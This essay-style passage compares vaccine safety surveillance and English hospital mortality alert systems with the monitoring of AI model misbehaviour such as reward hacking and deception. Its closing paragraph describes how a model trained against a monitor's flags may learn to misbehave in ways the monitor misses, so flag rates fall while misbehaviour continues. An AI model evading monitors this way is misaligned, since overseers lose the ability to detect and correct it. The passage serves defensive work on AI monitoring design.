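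### A test that needs no guess about the size of the risk

The main US system is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health plans set up in 1990. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) traces its statistics to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945. Like CUSUM, Wald's test compares the baseline rate with one higher rate that the analyst chooses in advance. If the analyst chooses badly, the test can signal late or not at all, and nobody knows how large a risk to look for with a new vaccine.

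The **maximised sequential probability ratio test** removes the choice by using whichever increase best fits the data so far. If n cases have occurred and the baseline predicts μ, the best-fitting increase is n/μ, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

n ln(n/μ) − (n − μ)

when n is larger than μ, and zero otherwise. A signal occurs when this reaches a threshold. The analyst also sets a maximum length for the surveillance, because the threshold has to cover all the tests up to that point.

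The four weeks in the earlier example had 5, 9, 7 and 10 confirmed cases, against a baseline of four a week. The total is 31 cases against 16 expected, which gives a statistic of 5.5. If the company plans to watch for a year and accepts a 5% chance of a false signal in that time, the threshold is about 3.8, so the test signals in week 4. The test can also detect a rise from four cases a week to five, after about 33 weeks on average. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling would tend to fall at five cases a week.

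Choosing the best-fitting increase after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence, so the maximised likelihood ratio is not an e-value. If the increase were fixed in advance, a threshold of 3.0 (the logarithm of 20) would be enough for the same 5% limit.

The test also adds up all the data since the start, which suits vaccines because any risk begins with the first doses. Under a two-year plan, a doubling at the start would produce a signal in about three weeks, but a doubling that began after a normal year would take about 12 weeks. An AI company could use the test after releasing a new model, but an e-detector or CUSUM is better for open-ended monitoring.

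*Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes an early use of the test, which monitored a new meningococcal vaccine with weekly data from eight health plans. Doctors and patients had sent in more reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after this vaccine. According to Gandhi and colleagues, Datalink data showed no association, which supported continuing the vaccinations. The data did show that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox raised the risk of seizures, and doctors went back to giving the chickenpox vaccine separately.

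### Twenty-three outcomes after COVID-19 vaccination

The Datalink's monitoring of the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines is the closest match to the company's 20 metrics. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021) covers weekly tests for 23 serious outcomes, including heart attack, stroke and Guillain-Barré syndrome. By late June 2021, 6.2 million people in eight health plans had received 11.8 million doses.

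The researchers compared people in the first 21 days after a dose with similar people who were 22 to 42 days past a dose on the same calendar day. Both groups had chosen to be vaccinated and were observed at the same stage of the pandemic, which removes two obvious sources of bias. An AI company gets a similar benefit from splitting the same week's traffic between an old and a new model.

A signal required a one-sided p-value below 0.0048, a cut-off meant to keep the chance of a false signal below 5% over two years of weekly tests. A Bonferroni correction for 104 weeks would have required 0.00048, ten times stricter. The looser cut-off can work because each week's test includes most of the data from the week before, so the tests are highly correlated.

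That 5% must be the limit for each outcome separately. If the 23 outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.0048 would already be 10% in a single week. Over two years, the chance of at least one false signal could be as high as 69%, and the average number of false signals could be slightly more than one. This is acceptable because a signal only starts an investigation.

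No outcome produced a signal. For heart attacks, the rate in the first 21 days was 1.02 times the comparison rate, with a 95% interval of 0.89 to 1.18, so a large increase was unlikely. Many other outcomes had wide intervals, so the lack of a signal for them is much weaker reassurance.

Appendicitis was 18% less common in the first 21 days (interval 7% to 27%), which suggests that the comparison was somewhat biased. Chance would produce a difference that large in at least one of 23 outcomes only about 3% of the time, and there is no obvious reason why the vaccines would prevent appendicitis. A bias of this size could also hide a small increase in another outcome.

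*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied the maximised test to the records of over 43 million vaccinated people. To check for bias, the study included colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition with no known link to vaccines, as a negative control. A signal for diverticulitis would have pointed to a fault in the method, but none appeared. The test did signal for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) before the Korean authorities acted on either. It did not signal for heart attacks, which later studies did not link to the vaccines.

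This is a good record, but the researchers ran the tests in hindsight and chose three outcomes whose links to the vaccines were already well studied. Four outcomes are also too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

The American system produced no signal for myocarditis, probably in part because its main test combined all ages. Jeong and colleagues tested each age group separately and found the signal for mRNA vaccines in people aged 12 to 64. An increase limited to some age groups is harder to detect in a total, as was the drop in quality on one topic in Li's experiments.

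Two other details of the Korean design would help an AI company. The researchers tested whether the risk exceeded a set margin, because in a population of millions even a trivial increase eventually becomes statistically significant. They also adjusted for late records. If hospitals had usually submitted 60% of their claims by the time of a test, the researchers reduced the expected count to 60%. A company whose reviewers have finished only 60% of a week's queue should expect 2.4 confirmed cases instead of four, so that it doesn't mistake a backlog for an improvement in behaviour.

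### From a signal to an explanation

Early signals tend to exaggerate the risk. With few expected cases, only a large excess can cross the threshold:

| Expected cases so far | Cases needed for a signal | Smallest increase that can signal |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 times |
| 4 | 11 | 2.8 times |
| 16 | 29 | 1.8 times |
| 64 | 88 | 1.4 times |

These figures use the threshold of 3.8. If a signal occurs when the baseline predicts only one case, the observed increase must be at least fivefold, even if the true increase is much smaller or there is none. Some systems also require at least two or three cases, because otherwise a single very early case could trigger a signal.

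Gandhi and colleagues report that early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix indicated a fivefold increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome, but that the increase did not last as surveillance continued. They cite this as an example of how early recipients can differ from later ones, since people at higher risk are often vaccinated first. Chance could also explain the change. But a signal that weakens may still be real, and the US drug regulator later added a warning about the syndrome to the vaccine's label.

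Customers who adopt a new AI model in its first week are also unusual. They may give it harder tasks and more permissions than later customers, so a company should expect the first estimates of misbehaviour to change.

Investigators therefore treat a signal as a reason to look further. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) call three tools indispensable. Temporal scan statistics search for an unusual cluster of cases at a particular time after vaccination. Further analyses control for confounding, meaning other differences between the groups that could explain the excess. In chart review, reviewers read the medical records to check whether the recorded cases are real. *H1N1 and seasonal influenza vaccine safety in the vaccine safety datalink project* describes using the first two to monitor flu vaccines in 2009 and 2010.

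Yih and colleagues found that some false signals had preventable causes, which the Datalink corrected, but that others are unavoidable in any such system. Correcting for repeated tests does not remove bias, and a biased comparison becomes more likely to produce a signal as data accumulate. OHDSI, a network of health-data researchers, warns in *Vaccine Surveillance Method in Observational Data* that one surveillance method may generate a high number of false positives. In a review of 31 monitoring systems, Leite (2018) found that only 75% of the studies addressed confounding at all.

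The last step is a separate study with better controls. For Shingrix, a team compared vaccinated people with similar people who had visited a doctor for a routine check-up. Such follow-up is less common than it should be. Of the 18 vaccine studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, only six went beyond detection to a fuller evaluation. Some of the other 12 may have had no signal to pursue, and some evaluations may have appeared in other papers. The reviewers work for Pfizer, a vaccine maker, but a low rate of follow-up does not obviously make the industry look good.

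Testing sooner can mean working with less complete records. Silva and Kulldorff compared testing schedules and concluded that surveillance systems should obtain data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive. Yet Datalink studies have sometimes waited 12 weeks for records to become complete. During the pandemic, researchers adjusted for missing records instead of waiting, as the Korean team did.

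### More than 16,000 charts of hospital deaths

The English system monitors far more series at once. A unit at Imperial College London keeps a separate CUSUM chart for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures at each of about 135 hospital trusts, the organisations that run one or more public hospitals. Each chart adds up the differences between patients' actual outcomes and their predicted risk of death. The prediction accounts for age, sex, other illnesses, deprivation and whether the admission was an emergency, so treating sicker patients does not count against a trust.

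The unit sets each chart's threshold so that the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% a year if mortality is normal. With 122 charts for each of 135 trusts, there are 16,470 charts in total, so about 16 or 17 false alarms a year are still likely. At the usual 5% level, there would be more than 800.

Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, counted 255 alerts in nearly three years and estimated that chance alone could explain up to 49 of them, a rough false discovery rate of up to 19%. They warn that the true rate may be higher, because some trusts have consistently above-average mortality, so a smaller random increase can take them over the threshold.

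The unit withholds alerts based on fewer than five expected deaths and repeat alerts within nine months. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the charts generated 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016, and trusts received 654. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), gets a copy of all of them.

Cecil, Bottle and colleagues describe an early alert from the system as critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, where inquiries later exposed severe failings in emergency care. Their unit runs the charts, and we can't infer from one success how many failing hospitals the charts missed. Still, the case shows that routine records can reveal a serious problem that the usual oversight has missed.

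For the alerts of 2011 to 2013, Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues examined the regulator's files. The CQC pursued 154 of 204 alerts and asked the trusts to investigate:

| Finding | Alerts, of 154 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Care could be improved | 106 | 69% |
| Errors in coding diagnoses or procedures | 77 | 50% |
| Poor care may have affected patients' outcomes | 38 | 25% |

The categories overlap. Nobody reviewed similar patients at trusts without an alert, so the 69% cannot be taken as the precision of the alerts. An earlier study had found avoidable deaths at every hospital it sampled, so a careful review might have found room for improvement almost anywhere. The reviewers also knew there had been an alert, which may have led them to look harder for faults. The 25% is closer to what the alerts were meant to find, although it too depends on the trusts' judgement of their own care.

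When a trust had several alerts for the same condition within a year, it reported poor care in 52% of cases, compared with 75% after a single alert. This is surprising, because persistent problems should make poor care more likely. Some charts may have kept signalling for reasons unrelated to care. The difference may also be due to chance, since there were only 27 groups of repeated alerts.

An AI company could avoid this uncertainty with little effort. Whenever a rate alarm leads reviewers to read 50 transcripts, they could also read 50 from a metric or period with no alarm, without being told which are which. If they find problems equally often in both sets, the alarm has not helped them find problems.

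### Did the alerts save lives?

Cecil, Bottle and colleagues tracked mortality before and after 172 alerts. The ratio of actual to expected deaths rose by 5% a month in the year before an alert. They report that mortality risk then fell by 61% in nine months and reached the expected level within 18 months.

The quarterly averages in the same study show a smaller fall:

| Period | Actual deaths a month | Expected deaths a month | Ratio |
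|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last three months up to the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| Months 1 to 3 after | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Months 4 to 6 after | 2.21 | 1.81 | 1.22 |
| Months 7 to 9 after | 2.37 | 1.96 | 1.21 |
| Months 10 to 12 after | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |

The ratio fell by 40%, from 1.89 to 1.14. The 61% figure appears to be relative to the level the ratio would have reached if it had kept rising by 5% a month, which is unlikely for a hospital.

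The timing is a bigger problem, because most of the fall came in the first three months, and a trust typically gets its letter about three months after the chart crosses the threshold. Hospitals may have been watching their own figures and acted before the letter arrived. The fall could also be regression to the mean, since a chart is most likely to cross the threshold after a run of bad luck, which usually ends whether or not anyone intervenes. The researchers also left out repeat alerts, which removed some of the trusts where mortality had stayed high. They conclude that they cannot tell whether the alerts had any effect.

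Likewise, if an AI company changes a system prompt after every rate alarm, the rate will often fall afterwards even if the change did nothing. The company could test a fix by applying it to a random half of the traffic and comparing the two halves, which no hospital regulator could do with patients' care.

### Sending inspectors by risk score

The CQC has about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 hospitals, surgeries, care homes and other providers. In 2013 it introduced *Intelligent Monitoring*, a tool that combined about 150 indicators for each hospital trust, from mortality and waiting times to staff surveys and reports by whistle-blowers. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. A trust's overall score was its total points as a percentage of the maximum possible. Trusts scoring 7% or more went into band 1, the highest risk, and those scoring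 less than 2.5% went into band 6, the lowest.

This is an averaged index, so it has the weakness described earlier. With 150 indicators, the highest possible total is 300 points. A trust with an elevated risk on three indicators and no risk on the rest would score 2% and fall in the lowest-risk band, even if all three indicators measured patient deaths.

*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the bands with the results of 103 later inspections, in which large teams of specialists rated each trust outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. In the three riskier bands, 39 of the 50 trusts (78%) got one of the two lower ratings, as did 43 of the 53 (81%) in the safer bands. The tool was right in 47.6% of cases, while predicting that every trust would get one of those two ratings would have been right in 80%.

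The tool did somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. Band 1 contained 27 trusts, including 6 of the 13 that inspectors rated inadequate. Inadequate trusts made up 22% of band 1, compared with 9% of the other bands. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but 13 inadequate trusts are too few to show that the score was useless for finding them.

A different tool makes the point clearer. Griffiths and Leaver (2017), in *Wisdom of patients*, averaged patients' ratings and comments from official review sites, Facebook and Twitter over 90 days. If the CQC had inspected the 80 hospitals with the lowest averages, 87.5% would have received one of the two lower ratings, compared with 72% for hospitals chosen at random. The researchers present this as a success where the official tool had failed. For the worst providers, however, the two did about equally well:

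| Tool | Share inspected | Inadequate providers caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Indicator score, band 1 trusts | 26% | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Patient feedback, lowest 50 trusts | 26% | 9 of 22 (41%) |
| Patient feedback, lowest 80 hospitals | 31% | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Inspecting a given share of providers at random would catch about the same share of the inadequate ones. Both tools do better than this, but inspectors who relied on either alone to choose where to go would still miss more than half of the inadequate providers. Patient feedback has the advantage of being available almost immediately and for individual hospitals instead of whole trusts.

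*Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the indicators would predict ratings if a regression gave each one its own weight, instead of simply adding them up. The regression fitted to the half of the trusts that the CQC inspected first reproduced all of their ratings, but it got 24% right for the other half, about what chance would give.

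This failure was almost inevitable. The researchers had 57 indicators and only 120 trusts with complete data, so half the sample gave about one trust per weight. A regression with so few trusts per weight fits noise almost perfectly, whether or not the indicators contain useful information. The researchers also found no useful model with machine learning methods, but those methods faced the same shortage of trusts.

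General practices, where family doctors work, provide a much larger sample. In *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), a model with 32 indicators correctly predicted the ratings of 79.7% of 5,988 practices. Predicting "good" for every practice would have been slightly more accurate, at 80.5%. The model identified none of the 172 practices rated inadequate, and the researchers conclude that its predictions were little better than chance.

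Their own table supports a more favourable reading. The model predicted a rating below good for 232 practices, and inspectors gave such a rating to 108 of them (47%), compared with 15% of all practices. An inspector who started with those 232 would have found such practices three times as often as one who chose at random, though the 232 include only 12% of all practices rated below good. The researchers fitted and tested the model on the same practices, but this should have inflated the result only slightly because there were nearly 6,000 practices and only 32 indicators.

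Overall accuracy did not show this because, when most cases belong to one category, a tool that is useful for ranking cases can still be less accurate than a rule that always predicts that category.

### The regulator's case

The CQC could reply that nobody intended the score to be used alone. Allen and colleagues note that the indicators for general practices were meant to help inspectors decide where to go first and what to examine, not to replace inspections. For hospitals, the CQC put trusts with known serious failings into the top band whatever their score, and it committed to inspecting every trust in the first round. Most of the trusts with good or outstanding ratings were inspected late in that round, which suggests that the CQC's overall judgement about priorities was better than the score.

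The CQC also had little choice but to target its inspections. *Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016) reports that England's first health quality regulator oversaw about 500 organisations, while the CQC became responsible for almost 50,000 providers. The government also required regulators to direct inspections by risk. A company that can review only 500 of a million transcripts has to target its reviews too.

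The inspectors' ratings are an imperfect standard. In an experiment that Allen and colleagues cite, individual CQC inspectors disagreed about the same written evidence, and the researchers considered judgements by teams more reliable. If ratings were wrong for one trust in five, a tool that identified poor care perfectly would appear only 80% accurate. The ratings were also coarse, since most hospital trusts got the same one, and a single rating for a whole trust may not reveal a failing ward.

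Beaussier and colleagues see a deeper difficulty in what "quality" means. The health department had redefined its standards for care four times in 20 years, adding clinical results, waiting times and patients' experience as priorities changed. Indicators and inspectors can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. The same could happen if an AI company's monitors count any false statement as deception and its reviewers count only deliberate ones.

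### What carries over to AI monitoring

The most useful practice to copy from the hospital charts is setting thresholds according to the number of charts and the number of false alarms that investigators can handle. The 0.1% figure would be a poor choice for the company in the example. With 20 metrics, it would produce one false alarm every 50 years, but the company would miss many real changes. The limit for COVID-19 vaccines, 5% for each outcome over two years, suits 20 metrics much better and would give at most one false alarm every two years on average.

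Negative controls can also be used in AI monitoring. The company could track something that a new model should not affect, such as the share of requests written in French. If that share and the rate of reward hacking both jump in the same week, the mix of users has probably changed.

The fields differ most in how often the monitored product changes. A vaccine stays the same for years, while an AI company may replace its model after a few weeks. If a model lasts six weeks and reviewers normally confirm four cases of a behaviour a week, the expected total is 24. The maximised test would need about 39 cases to signal, an increase of 60%. Smaller increases would go unnoticed in each model and could build up from one model to the next, so the company also needs a chart that runs across releases.

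The company has one great advantage over vaccine investigators. It can rerun a saved task that went wrong with a different model, prompt or set of permissions and see which change stops the misbehaviour, whereas nobody can treat the same patient again without the vaccine. A single rerun may not reproduce the misbehaviour, as OpenAI noted. If the model misbehaves in a tenth of reruns, the company needs 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

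When one hospital provides poor care, the other 134 trusts are unaffected and can still be used to estimate normal mortality. A fault in an AI model appears everywhere the model runs, so comparing customers with one another may reveal nothing, and the company needs an earlier model as its comparison. Delay is also more harmful for the same reason. The London unit sent its letters a median of 15 weeks after a chart crossed its threshold. In 15 weeks, the company in the example would produce 15 million transcripts, and a behaviour that had doubled to 2 in 10,000 would occur 3,000 times. But a correction to the model also reaches every customer at once.

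Hospitals, unlike vaccines, can react to surveillance. Most hospital trusts appear to have changed some of their data after alerts about heart attacks and sepsis, according to Cecil, Bottle and colleagues. The changes did not explain the fall in deaths, since they slightly raised the ratio of actual to expected deaths. An AI model has more opportunity to affect its own record than a hospital does, because it writes much of the text that monitors read. If developers train a model to avoid a monitor's flags, it may learn to misbehave in ways that the monitor does not detect, and the flag rate would then fall while the misbehaviour continued. Developers should therefore keep at least one monitor out of training and compare its flags with those of the monitors used in training.
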